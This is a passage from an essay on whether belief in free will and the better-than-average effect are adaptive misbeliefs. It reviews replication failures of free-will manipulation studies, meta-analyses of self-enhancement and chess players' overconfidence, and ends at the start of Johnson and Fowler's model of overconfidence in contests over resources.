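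Flanagan (2010) argues in *"Can do" attitudes* that psychologists have grouped hopes, attitudes and expectations with false beliefs. When Muhammad Ali boasted about what he would do to Joe Frazier in Manila, he may have been trying to undermine Frazier's confidence rather than reporting a belief. Two opposing tennis players can each correctly believe that they *can* win. Flanagan's test is whether a person quickly gives up the supposed belief when strong evidence goes against it, which would suggest it was not an illusion. For example, someone who says they won't get divorced, but stops saying so when it happens, may never have had an illusion.

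This would make many apparent illusions of control harmless. A gambler who throws the dice gently because it might help has made a smaller mistake, if any, than one who is sure that it will. But Flanagan also writes that good tennis players start a match believing that they *will* win, and McKay and Dennett focus on this claim. If both players believe it, one of them is wrong, and the mistaken player may still have played better for believing it.

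## What would belief in free will be good for, and does it work?

Belief in free will could be useful, as a tennis player's misplaced confidence might be, if it made people try harder, behave better or hold each other to account. Several writers have argued that it does. Since 2008, psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments in which they tried to change people's belief in free will, and in some, they also measured how people then behaved.

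### A push to act

In 2004, the psychologist Richard Rakos made an early case that, over human history, people who believed they had an inner power of free choice influenced their surroundings more effectively, restrained themselves better and left more offspring. He summarises the argument in *Applied Behavior Analysis* (Rakos, 2006).

In *Belief in Free Will*, Rakos, Laurene and colleagues (2008) suggest that the belief matters when someone faces several courses of action that each bring some reward. It would make the person more likely to choose actively, and it would make choosing more rewarding, because a "sense of autonomy" is pleasant in its own right, as food is. Better decisions would then lead to better health and, eventually, more children. The researchers compare the belief with pregnancy sickness, which helps keep toxins away from the fetus during its most vulnerable months.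 Each is supposed to be an adaptation to one particular problem.

Rakos belongs to the behaviourist school of B. F. Skinner, but the two disagree about where the belief came from and whether it is useful. Skinner thought that culture had produced it within the last five to twenty thousand years, and that it now did harm because people who explain an action by a free choice stop looking for its causes. On his view, a culture could give up the belief as it could any other custom. If Rakos is right, the belief evolved biologically tens or hundreds of thousands of years ago, and culture can change its form but can hardly remove it.

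The evidence for the older date is circumstantial. Rakos notes that the public accepts behavioural treatment more readily for people with developmental disabilities than for people with psychosis, and suggests this is because the public assumes the first group needs less autonomy. Rakos also suggests that communities modelled on Skinner's novel *Walden Two* failed partly because they restricted autonomy. Both have other possible explanations, and Rakos calls them "musings". In the 2008 survey of 76 school pupils and 85 college students, stronger belief in free will was correlated with higher self-esteem, but that doesn't show which came first.

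It is also unclear whether the benefit would come from believing in free will or from the sense of agency. Rakos and colleagues describe the innate part of the belief as closer to a bodily emotion than to an opinion, and treat free will as one of several forms that culture gives it. That sounds more like the sense of agency than a belief that one could have chosen otherwise. A hunter who thinks "if I set a trap here, I will probably eat" has all the motivation he needs, and what he thinks is true. It is hard to see what he would gain by also believing that nothing had settled beforehand that he would set it there.

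### Is it a misbelief at all?

In *The (mis)management of agency* (2010), a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, Randolph-Seng proposed that belief in free will is an adaptive misbelief. If this is right, the belief belongs in the same category as positive illusions, the only candidates McKay and Dennett had accepted.

McKay and Dennett reply that there are several varieties of free will. Science has plausibly shown that some don't exist, but they think it hasn't undermined the ones that matter to people. They argue that belief in those varieties is crucial to mental health and also true, so it can't be a misbelief. They compare this belief to the "user illusion" of a computer's desktop, which they also see as a simplification, not a falsehood.

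McKay and Dennett then concede a point that brings them closer to Randolph-Seng. Many people find it obvious that "real" free will would take something like a miracle, and this intuition is very hard to shift. McKay and Dennett see that as possible evidence that people are born inclined to believe in a kind of free will that determinism would rule out. They think this belief is false but may once have been adaptive, because it left our ancestors "unburdened by misbegotten worries about causation and fatalism", though they don't think anyone needs it today.

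This would have helped only ancestors who could worry that earlier causes fix every choice. It is easier to imagine them worrying about fate, since people can believe in destiny without knowing any physics. But the remedy for fatalism is the belief that effort makes a difference, and that belief is true whether or not determinism is true.

Smithdeal (2013), in *Beyond Positive Illusions*, argues that McKay and Dennett's reply fails. An adaptive misbelief brings its benefits whether or not it is true, so Smithdeal would set aside the question of truth and ask where belief in free will comes from. Smithdeal suggests that it comes from the experience of control that certain mental systems produce, and concludes that the belief is "ungrounded", or lacking proper support, and raises fitness in its own right.

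A misbelief is by definition false, but Smithdeal's argument could show at most that belief in free will is useful and poorly supported. The experience of control is reasonable evidence that a person is controlling something, though it isn't evidence that the same past could have led to a different choice. Only this second, libertarian part of the belief is clearly ungrounded, and its benefit is also the hardest to identify.

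### Blame and praise

Clark and colleagues look for the benefit in how people treat one another. Science Trends' *An Evolutionary Perspective On Free Will Belief* explains that people punish those who harm them or their group, even at great sacrifice, and that a reputation for doing so deters others. Most people also think that only someone who acted freely deserves blame. Believing in free will might therefore make it easier to punish harmful people ruthlessly.

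Evidence suggests that people express more belief in free will in general when they have just learned of someone's harmful behaviour. In a series of studies from 2018, participants attributed the most free will to bad actions, less to good ones and the least to neutral ones. They saw more freedom in a bad action the more it outraged them and the more they wanted to punish it. They saw more freedom in a good action if it was unusual or had taken willpower.

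This suggests that wanting to blame someone strengthens belief in free will. For the evolutionary argument to hold, the belief must also make people punish more, or punish better, because otherwise it brings no benefit. Survey results on this are mixed. Rakos and colleagues review one survey from 1959 in which believers in free will were more punitive than determinists, one from 1982 in which they were more lenient, and one from 1988 that found no relationship. In a 2001 study, the most punitive people were those at either extreme. In Rakos and colleagues' own survey, college students who believed more strongly in free will were more likely to support punishment for retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation. Among the school pupils surveyed, the belief was related only to support for retribution.

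Punishment can also deter without any belief in free choice. Science Trends quotes Don Corleone in *The Godfather*, who warns a room of rivals that he will blame some of them if his son dies, even from a lightning strike. The threat gives all of them a reason to keep his son safe, though nobody thinks the lightning would be a rival's free choice.

Clark and colleagues add that blaming those who can't respond to blame, such as infants, wastes effort. They suspect that people evolved to see free will in those whose behaviour blame or praise could change. If so, we call someone free when *other people* can influence them, which is odd if free will means independence from outside causes. Krueger (2026) similarly argues in *Free Will: Reality and Perception* that punishment can deter someone only if their later choices depend on what happened to them earlier, so it could not influence a choice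 with no causes.

This part of the hypothesis would make the belief mostly accurate. People who would respond to blame usually also respond to reasons, which is what Fischer and Ravizza require for free will. A compatibilist could therefore accept that selection shaped our judgements of freedom and still say that most of them are true. The errors would come from anger, when people see more freedom in an action because they want to punish it.

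### The two minds

A popular thought experiment suggests a more basic benefit. It compares two simple brains, perhaps those of fish, long before there were humans. One knows that the universe is deterministic and that it can't change the outcome of anything. The other wrongly believes that it chooses freely and can change things. The second pursues its goals with more energy, while the first may do nothing. In this story, we descend from the second and have inherited its illusion.

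But the first brain has also made a mistake. Determinism doesn't imply that it can't affect outcomes. In a deterministic world, a fish that finds food still finds it *because* it searched, and would have gone hungry if it had stayed where it was. The idea that things will turn out the same whatever anyone does is fatalism. The thought experiment gives one brain both determinism and fatalism, gives the other neither, and then credits the difference to belief in free will. If the two ideas are separated, there are four possible minds:

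| | Thinks effort affects outcomes | Thinks effort is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks its choices are undetermined | Looks for food | Stays where it is |
| Thinks its choices are determined | Looks for food | Stays where it is |

Only the column affects what the mind does. A patient in the top right cell might think that she freely chooses whether to take a medicine but that God has already decided whether she will recover. A patient in the bottom left cell is a determinist who takes the medicine because it works.

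Simple animals probably have neither belief. McKay and Dennett mention that newly hatched ducklings follow the first large moving thing they see. Ducklings can do this without any belief about whether they could have stayed behind. Hunger, fear and similar drives made animals act long before any animal could think about the causes of its choices.

Selection can also work only on variants that exist. Belief in determinism could have been selected against only if some of our distant ancestors had held it, and fish could not have held it. The first creature that believed in free will was competing with creatures that had no opinion on the matter, and the thought experiment gives no reason to expect them to have been less active than the believer.

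People who say meditation removed their feeling of free will reportedly go on behaving much as they did before. A defender of the thought experiment can reply that these people formed their habits while they still had the feeling, so the illusion may matter mainly to the young. The ducklings make this hard to believe as a general rule, but it could still be true of humans, who can think about causes and draw bad conclusions from them. Someone who hears that every choice has a cause might decide that effort is pointless or that nothing is their fault, and belief in free will might prevent this. Psychologists can test that idea by giving people arguments against free will and observing how they behave afterward.

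### Reading Francis Crick and cheating at arithmetic

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, did this in two experiments. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick, one that called free will an illusion and one that discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault, the computer would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Those who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, against about 10 times for the others. They also scored lower on belief in free will, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in cheating.

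In this experiment a student could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. In the second experiment, with 122 students in five groups, cheating required action. One group spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, such as one that calls people "biological computers". Another read statements in favour of free will, and a third read neutral facts about subjects such as sugar cane. These three groups then took a test of 15 problems, marked their own answers, shredded the answer sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. In two comparison groups, the experimenter marked the answers.

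The students who had read the statements against free will and marked their own work took more money than the others. That comparison was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01), but the overall test for differences among the five groups was not significant in the corrected statistics (*p* = 0.068). Because of the shredding, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group of students had taken in total. They point out that one or two people in each small group could have done all the cheating.

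In 2009, Baumeister and colleagues reported that weakening belief in free will also made people less helpful and more aggressive. They reasoned that self-control takes energy, and that people who doubt free will are less willing to make that effort. On its blog, ABAI (2026), the international association for behaviour analysis, quotes them as suspecting that most cultures promote the belief because it is socially useful. ABAI criticises Skinner's followers for having no data of their own, and concludes that the only hard evidence supports a benefit. That conclusion was much too generous by 2026, because other researchers had been trying to repeat these results for years.

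### What happened when others tried

The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies, of which Vohs and Schooler's experiment was the most cited. The replicators failed to change participants' belief in free will and found no effect on cheating. Possible reasons were that participants found Crick's prose hard to follow or that the questionnaire was unreliable. A later test with 621 participants compared the old materials with a clearer text and a better questionnaire, and the improvements made no difference.

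In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues reported five more studies, with 162 to 982 participants each. They registered their plans for four of these in advance. Two studies tested only whether the statements changed belief. The other three, with 1,533 participants in all, also gave people a chance to cheat in an online version of the self-payment task. The researchers called their attempts "largely unsuccessful" and concluded that even the belief is harder to change than earlier work had implied.

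They also calculated the size of the original effects. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, the passage lowered belief in free will by 1.20 standard deviations and raised cheating by 0.88. If the change in belief caused all the extra cheating, then lowering belief by one standard deviation raised cheating by about 0.73 standard deviations (0.88 / 1.20), which would be a remarkably strong influence for an abstract opinion.

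The most complete evidence comes from Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, from the original study, was one of its authors. They analysed changes in belief separately from changes in behaviour. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people who had met arguments against free will scored higher:

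| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.06 to +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | +0.26 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

So the arguments do weaken belief in free will a little, but their average effects on cheating, conformity and punishment were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, even before correction. For cheating, the plausible range was −0.12 to 0.91.

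The correction matters most for antisocial behaviour. Small experiments give noisy results, and researchers are more likely to publish the striking ones, so a collection of small published studies tends to exaggerate. To allow for this, Genschow and colleagues fitted a line

*g* = *a* + *b* × SE

where *g* is an experiment's effect and SE is its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. The value of *a* estimates what a perfectly precise experiment would find. Without this bias, *b* should be near zero, but here it was about 3. An experiment with 15 people in each group has a standard error of roughly 0.37, and one with 100 in each group has a standard error of roughly 0.14. On this line, the smaller experiment would report an effect about 0.7 larger, which is twice the average effect. The corrected estimate was zero or below, and Genschow and colleagues report it as zero. They warn that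 corrections of this kind can be unreliable, particularly for the last three rows of the table, which include few experiments.

The effect on antisocial behaviour was no larger in experiments that had clearly changed belief in free will (0.30) than in the rest (0.37), so these results don't support the idea that behaviour changed only where belief did. In separate research that Genschow and colleagues cite, reading arguments against free will changed professional judges' beliefs but not their judgments.

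Despite these results, the belief could still influence behaviour. Suppose that lowering it by one standard deviation increases cheating by 0.2 standard deviations. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then increase cheating by only 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group. The change in belief also seems to fade within a single session, averaging 0.38 when researchers measured it straight after the text and 0.21 when they measured it after another task. The texts also make people less likely to believe that mind and body are separate and more likely to believe in fate, so even a reliable change in behaviour might have nothing to do with free will.

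Correlational studies avoid the problem of weak texts, but they don't isolate the effect of believing in free will. People who believe in it more strongly tend to be more satisfied with their jobs and more in favour of retributive punishment. They are also more likely to be religious, to be politically conservative and to think that the world is just, and any of these could explain the other differences. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2023 follow-up to Baumeister and colleagues' work as successful because believers in free will were again more willing to help. According to the 2023 paper's title, however, belief in dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, predicted helping better than belief in free will did.

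### A belief found almost everywhere

Vohs and Schooler cite a 1998 survey in 36 countries in which over 70 per cent of people agreed that their fate was in their own hands. Science Trends calls belief in free will a near cultural universal, and argues that people would hardly hold such a vague idea so widely and fervently unless it had been important for human flourishing.

The survey question was about control over the course of one's life, though, and a determinist could agree with it. Answers also depend on how researchers ask. In four older studies, researchers told students the questions were about free will and determinism, and the students scored around 39 out of a possible 63, which is only moderate belief. Rakos and colleagues found much stronger belief when they scattered 22 items about free will through a longer questionnaire on social attitudes. It also matters what people take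 "free will" to mean, which Lam and Yeung (2025) systematically review in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*.

Even if belief in free will is universal, it need not be an adaptation. If the impression of open options comes with planning, every human group will have it. Universality doesn't settle the dispute between Skinner and Rakos either, since a useful custom can spread everywhere. ABAI compares belief in free will to the Hindu reverence for cows, which the anthropologist Marvin Harris thought had survived because living cows supply milk and other necessities. McKay and Dennett ask for evidence that people or groups with a belief do better than those without it before they accept this kind of explanation for religion. If every society believes in free will, there is no society without the belief to use for comparison.

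The experiments can't fill this gap, because nearly all took place in the United States or Europe. Texts arguing against free will had about twice as much effect on belief in American samples as in European ones (effect sizes of 0.36 and 0.19), and Genschow and colleagues found too few experiments from other continents to analyse.

### Do believers make better partners?

Krueger, who thinks libertarian free will cannot exist, accepts that the early findings on moral behaviour failed to replicate, but reports two other possible benefits. One is a more flattering view of oneself. About a third of people claim to have more free will than the average person, and hardly anyone claims to have less. The other is social. People are more willing to enter a game in which their results depend on another player, and more likely to trust that player, if the player believes in free will. This preference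 is strongest among people who believe in free will themselves.

Believers may not deserve this trust. Krueger suggests that people expect believers to be more cooperative, as the early studies had claimed they were, and that this expectation is enough to bring people together. It is also unclear whether people choose believers in order to cooperate with them or to exploit them. If it is to exploit them, being chosen is no advantage.

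If the benefit is real, it comes from other people knowing that someone believes in free will, so declaring the belief would work as well as holding it. The benefit also depends on many people already believing. A lone sceptic might struggle to find partners, which could keep the belief common, but the first believer in a population would gain nothing. Krueger's finding might therefore help to explain why the belief persists, but not how it began.

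### From the laboratory to the distant past

Even if Vohs and Schooler's results had replicated perfectly, they would be awkward evidence for an adaptation, because the students who doubted free will went home with more money. An adaptive misbelief must benefit the person who holds it. Honesty can do that if other people notice and reward it, but the experiment worked only because nobody could tell who had cheated. Punishment raises the same problem, because it makes the whole group safer while the punisher takes the risk.

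The experiments also make the wrong comparison. An evolutionary explanation has to compare believers with people who never formed the belief at all. The experiments instead take adults who have believed in free will for most of their lives, and who grew up with laws, habits and moral rules, and give them a few minutes of reading, such as a passage by Francis Crick. Genschow and colleagues point out that strong beliefs influence behaviour most but are the hardest to change, so the people whose answers shift may be those for whom the belief never mattered much. People can also have firm views about cheating that don't depend on what they think about free will.

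Failed replications are equally weak evidence *against* an adaptation, because selection can act on advantages far too small for a psychologist to detect. Suppose that believers leave 1 per cent more descendants than non-believers, and that children reliably inherit the belief. The ratio of believers to non-believers then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes

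ln(9,801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924 generations

or about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. A disadvantage of the same size would remove the belief just as quickly. To find out which it was, researchers would need to compare how many descendants people leave when they have held different beliefs all their lives, for reasons unconnected with their religion, health or wealth.

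## What does the better-than-average effect show about lasting errors?

Belief in free will is hard to study as an error because philosophers disagree about what would make it false. Most people also believe they are above the average of their peers, and researchers can check this belief against numbers. This tendency is called the better-than-average effect. Of about a million American students who took the SAT, a university entrance test, in 1976–77, 85 per cent thought they were above average at getting along with others. In a survey at the University of Nebraska, 94 per cent of the teaching staff rated themselves as above-average teachers. If many of these people are wrong, and stay wrong despite plenty of evidence, errors about the self can last.

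### How large the effect is

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 291 samples, totalling more than 950,000 participants. The studies measured the effect in four ways. Some asked people to compare themselves with the average person on a scale whose midpoint meant "about the same". Others asked people to rate themselves and the average person separately. A few made people choose between "above average" and "below average", and the rest asked what percentage of their peers they outranked.

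To put the results on one scale, Zell and colleagues divided the average departure from the midpoint (or the average gap between the two ratings) by its standard deviation:

*d* = (average rating − midpoint) / standard deviation

The overall result was 0.78. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about 78 per cent of people place themselves above the midpoint. The size varied a great deal:

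| Who or what | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.89 |
| Abilities | 0.51 |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 |
| Western participants | 0.98 |
| East Asian participants | 0.40 |
| People aged 20 (predicted) | 0.88 |
| People aged 70 (predicted) | 0.44 |

The negative figure means most people think they are worse than average at difficult things such as juggling. The cultural gap comes from 11 studies that tested both groups in the same way. In three of these, the gap disappeared for traits that matter more in East Asian cultures, such as being cooperative and loyal (1.03 for East Asians, 0.96 for Westerners). Men and women did not differ.

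Zell and colleagues found little sign that journals had inflated the overall figure by publishing only striking results. Even under their harshest assumption about selective publication, it fell only to 0.50. But the figure for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09, so the evidence that people overrate their abilities is weaker than it first appears.

Frankish suspected that people accept flattering views of themselves without really believing them, and would become more modest if they had an incentive to be accurate. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias, and others in which people bet money that they would outrank their peers. The effect also persists when a second task occupies people's attention, and it is larger in studies that ask about many traits. People may often answer from a simple rule, "I am better than average", without comparing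 themselves with anyone.

### How most people can be right

In Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown called it "logically impossible" for most people to be better than the average person. This is wrong if "average" means the mean. Suppose that ten drivers have caused the following numbers of accidents:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6

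The total is 10, so the mean is 1. Seven of the ten drivers have a better record than that because two bad drivers pull the mean up. Most people cannot beat the median, the middle value in the ranking, which here is 0. Studies that ask for a percentage of peers avoid this problem and still find an effect of 0.62, so skewed distributions can't be the whole explanation.

A second innocent explanation is that people know more about themselves than about others. Moore and Healy show how this can make a favourable comparison reasonable. Suppose a student expects an average score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, then finds it easy and learns that she got 9. Either the quiz was easy for everyone or she is unusually good at it. If she thinks these explain equal shares of the variation in scores, her best guess for the other students is

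5 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 7

If everyone gets 9 on an easy quiz and estimates that the others got 7, they will all conclude that they beat the average by 2 points. On a hard quiz where everyone gets 1, they will all estimate that the others got 3 and conclude that they did worse than average. This fits the finding that people tend to rate themselves below average at hard abilities, which a simple desire to feel superior does not explain.

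Most people in a group may think they are better than the median and still be reasoning well. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, imagine equal numbers of bad, middling and excellent drivers, whose chances of an accident in a given period are 80, 40 and 0 per cent. Nobody knows at first which kind of driver they are. In a group of 45, with 15 of each kind, 3 bad drivers, 9 middling drivers and all 15 excellent drivers would avoid an accident. These 27 drivers are 60 per cent of the group, and each can correctly put their chance of being in the top third at 15 in 27.

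Such reasoning cannot excuse every result. In a 1981 study, 82.5 per cent of American participants placed themselves in the top 30 per cent for driving skill. If each of them thought this at least 50 per cent likely, and their judgements were sound, at least 41 per cent of the whole group (0.5 × 82.5) should have been in the top 30 per cent.

Benoît and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They asked 74 students their chance of finishing in the top half on an easy quiz, and used a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Individual estimates could differ, but accurate ones would average 50 per cent across the group. The students' estimates averaged 67 per cent. Those with perfect scores on a five-question practice quiz gave themselves a 71 per cent chance and succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Those who had got three or four right gave themselves almost the same chance but succeeded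 only about 40 per cent of the time.

This looks like real error, though exaggerating had little effect on the students' earnings. Overstating their chance by 30 percentage points reduced their expected payment by less than 54 cents, and some may have enjoyed betting on themselves. Two earlier experiments with suitable tests had found no such bias. So part of the better-than-average effect is probably a mistake, but we can't tell how large that part is from the size of the effect in surveys.

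### The illusion of being more moral

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate the reasonable part of the better-than-average effect from the unreasonable part. They asked 270 people how well 30 traits described themselves and the average person, and how desirable each trait was. The traits concerned morality (such as "honest"), competence ("hard working") and sociability ("warm").

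Someone who knows little about strangers can use herself as a guide to them, but she may be unusual, so her view of them should be less extreme than her view of herself. How much less extreme depends on how alike people are. Tappin and McKay measured this likeness, *c*, by how closely one person's self-ratings tracked the average self-rating. If *c* were 1, a person's self-ratings would be a perfect guide.

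They then measured how steeply ratings rose as traits became more desirable. Let *s* be this slope for people's ratings of themselves and *o* the slope for their ratings of the average person. The whole gap, *s* − *o*, splits into two parts:

- reasonable part: *o*/*c* − *o*
- unreasonable part: *s* − *o*/*c*

| Traits | *s* | *o* | *c* | Unreasonable part | People who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
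| Morality | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Competence | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 50% |

For sociability, people's modest view of others was entirely reasonable, because self-ratings varied so much that one person's were a poor guide to anyone else's. For morality, nearly everyone rated themselves highly, so participants should have expected the average person to do the same, but they did not.

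The method takes people's descriptions of themselves as the standard for what the average person is like. If everyone exaggerates their own honesty, a low opinion of strangers might be accurate and the self-ratings wrong. The two sets of ratings are inconsistent either way, but the method can't show which is wrong. Tappin and McKay also mention that trusting a dishonest stranger may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. If so, a low opinion of strangers could be useful even if a high opinion of oneself brought no benefit.

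### Chess players who know their rating

Honesty has no official score, so people can easily keep a flattering view of their own. Chess ability does have one. Tournament players receive a public number, usually an Elo rating, which goes up when they win and down when they lose. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should on average take this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

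1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Patrick Heck, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025). The players averaged 18.8 years of tournament experience, and on average they thought their true strength was 89 points above their rating. Under the rating formula, a player who really was 89 points stronger than an opponent would earn 62.5 per cent of the points against them, instead of 50 per cent. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Heck said he would not feel good about facing someone 89 points stronger.

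Ratings can lag behind ability, so a player who is improving quickly may be right to claim a higher rating. But a year later, only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. Temporary bad luck can't explain the average gap either, because other players' good luck should balance it. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60 per cent of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

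The best players judged their strength accurately, while the weakest overestimated theirs the most. The survey can't show whether feedback gradually corrected the best players' estimates or whether players who judge themselves accurately are more likely to become strong. It also can't show how overconfident the other players would have been without ratings, so feedback may have reduced their error without removing it.

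People may also know how they rank and still overestimate their next performance. *Unskilled and optimistic* reports that people made overconfident predictions even though they judged their relative skill accurately and got feedback after every session. Their mistake is a prediction, which past results can't directly refute.

### Are positive illusions good for people?

In 1988, Taylor and Brown argued that most mentally healthy people have positive illusions, and that these help them to be happy, care about others and work productively, especially under threat. Many psychologists had previously held that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately.

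Part of Taylor and Brown's case was that depressed people seemed more accurate, but later studies of control over a light failed to confirm this. In *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994), they replied to the critics Randall Colvin and Jack Block that depression was beside the point. They argued that most healthy adults have illusions, so accuracy can't be essential to health. That follows, but it doesn't show that illusions contribute to health, because people may be healthy despite them.

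Colvin and Block also doubted that the self-ratings were illusions. They argued that students at elite universities may really be better than most people at many things, and that people define qualities in ways that suit them. Taylor and Brown answered that students also rate themselves above others at their own university, and that seriously ill patients rate themselves above patients with the same disease. They saw flattering definitions as a way to maintain an illusion. But if one driver takes "good" to mean careful and another takes it to mean quick, both may be right to rate themselves above average by their own standards, and they are mistaken only if they assume that everyone else shares those standards.

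Taylor and Brown narrowed their claim about control to mild exaggeration in matters that people can partly influence. They noted that without this limit, people who think they make the sun rise would count as models of mental health. They also described men with HIV who were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men without the virus were. The more optimistic men looked after their health better. The illusion did not lead to carelessness in this case, but men who were coping well for other reasons might also have become more optimistic.

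Results depend heavily on how researchers define an inflated self-view. *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error* gives the example of Enzo, who rates his intelligence at 8 out of 10 and other people's at 5, while his peers rate his at 7. He rates himself 3 points above others, but only 1 point above his peers' rating of him, so by their judgement he has earned the other 2 points. In *Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides and Gregg report that rating oneself above others often goes with good outcomes, while rating oneself above one's peers' rating often goes with bad ones, as one would expect if the first measure partly reflects real merit.

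Zell and colleagues found that people who rated themselves further above average had higher self-esteem (a correlation of 0.34) and were more satisfied with their lives (0.33). Each correlation accounts for about 11 per cent of the differences between people, and we can't tell from either which came first. Zell and colleagues also describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and others, which found that inflated self-views of many kinds had a small to moderate link with feeling well and almost none with being well liked. Taylor (2003) had found links with both. In Tappin and McKay's data, unreasonable moral superiority, the strongest of the three illusions, had no relationship with self-esteem.

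Chen (2025), in *Adaptive value of positive illusions*, reviews the evidence more favourably and concludes that moderate illusions help people cope with illness and get on with their partners, while extreme ones do harm. Moderation may well be best, but Chen classifies extreme self-regard as arrogance, not positive illusion, which makes it hard for any harmful case to count against the theory. Chen also asserts that evolution built these illusions into human genes, though people can feel better without leaving more descendants.

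### Compared with belief in free will

People's views of their own ability can often be checked. A group's percentile ranks must average 50 whatever its members think of themselves, and a chess player's results show whether a rating is too low. There is no similar check on the libertarian belief that one could have chosen otherwise, because nobody can rerun the morning with exactly the same past to see whether the woman in the lift waits. Researchers can test only smaller claims, such as whether she controlled the doors. This difference in testability is smaller for moral traits, which have no agreed measure and show the strongest better-than-average effect.

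Surprisingly, chess players often keep overestimating their ability despite feedback that could in principle correct them, so their overconfidence needs more explanation than belief in free will does. Daily life provides no such test of belief in free will, and philosophical arguments, the nearest thing to a correction, weakened it only a little in experiments. That belief could therefore last without any special resistance to evidence, because people encounter so little evidence about it.

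Correcting overconfidence would also change behaviour more than correcting a belief in libertarian free will. In another experiment by Benoît and colleagues, 52 per cent of students turned down an even chance of $10 to bet that they would score in the top 30 per cent. Only a third of those who bet did so, and an accurate view of themselves would have led many to take the even chance. A person who stops believing in libertarian free will but still thinks that effort matters has no obvious reason to act differently, and experiments have found no dependable change. Natural selection acts on beliefs through what they lead people to do, so it could have favoured or opposed overconfidence quite strongly while having little effect on beliefs about whether choices are determined.

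People widely believe that they are better than average and that they have free will, but both beliefs vary. The better-than-average effect shrinks with age, depends on what a culture values, and reverses for difficult skills, where people tend to rate themselves below average. Belief in free will looks weaker or stronger depending on which questions researchers ask. The two beliefs also overlap, since some people think they have more free will than the average person.

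The chess players show that a systematic error about oneself can last for years in people who receive precise feedback and otherwise manage well. The persistence of belief in free will is therefore poor evidence that the belief is true. Persistence is equally poor evidence that selection favoured the belief, or that it favoured overconfidence. People can keep a flattering self-image because acquaintances are polite, because they choose their own definitions of a trait, or because they know their own good deeds better than anyone else's. None of these explanations requires the error to have helped anyone's ancestors. An evolutionary case for overconfidence has to show that people who overrate themselves would leave more descendants than people who don't, and the best-known attempt concerns contests over resources.

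## When does overconfidence beat an accurate self-view?

In 2011, the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in which people who overrate their own strength can leave more descendants than people who judge it correctly.

### Two rivals and one resource

Two individuals come across something that is worth *r* to either of them, such as food. Each decides whether to claim it. If only one does, that one gets it without a fight. If neither does, it goes to waste. If both do, they fight, which costs each of them *c*, and the stronger one wins. The expected gain in fitness for either of them is

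*W* = *r* × *P*(only I claim) + (*r* − *c*) × *P*(both claim, I am stronger) − *c* × *P*(both claim, I am weaker)

If both could see exactly who was stronger, the stronger would claim and the weaker would concede, and nobody would need a bias. Johnson and Fowler assume that they can't. In the simplest version, each individual misjudges the rival's strength by a fixed amount *ε*, too high half the time and too low the other half. Each may also misjudge their own strength by *k*, which is positive for overconfident individuals, negative for underconfident ones and zero for unbiased ones. Everyone follows the same rule, which is to claim if they think they are stronger. If *a* is an individual's true lead over the rival (negative if the individual is weaker), the rule is

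claim if *a* + *k* > *ν*, where *ν* is +*ε* or −*ε*

If *ε* = 1, an unbiased individual who is stronger than their rival by 0.5 will think the rival is stronger half the time, and walk away from a resource they could have won. With *k* = 1, the same individual always claims the resource, because overestimating their own strength makes up for overestimating the rival's.

The bias does harm when the individual is much weaker. Someone who is weaker by 1.5 never claims if unbiased, but with *k* = 1 claims half the time and loses every fight that follows. As with shaking branches for fruit, these claims are worth making only if the chance of success, here the chance that the rival yields, is above *c*/(*r* + *c*). With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, the rival has to yield more than one time in three. An unbiased rival with a lead of 1.5 never yields, because an error of 1 is too small to make it misjudge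 who is stronger.

With the same values of *r* and *c*, these are the average gains against an unbiased rival:

| True position | Unbiased | Overconfident (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
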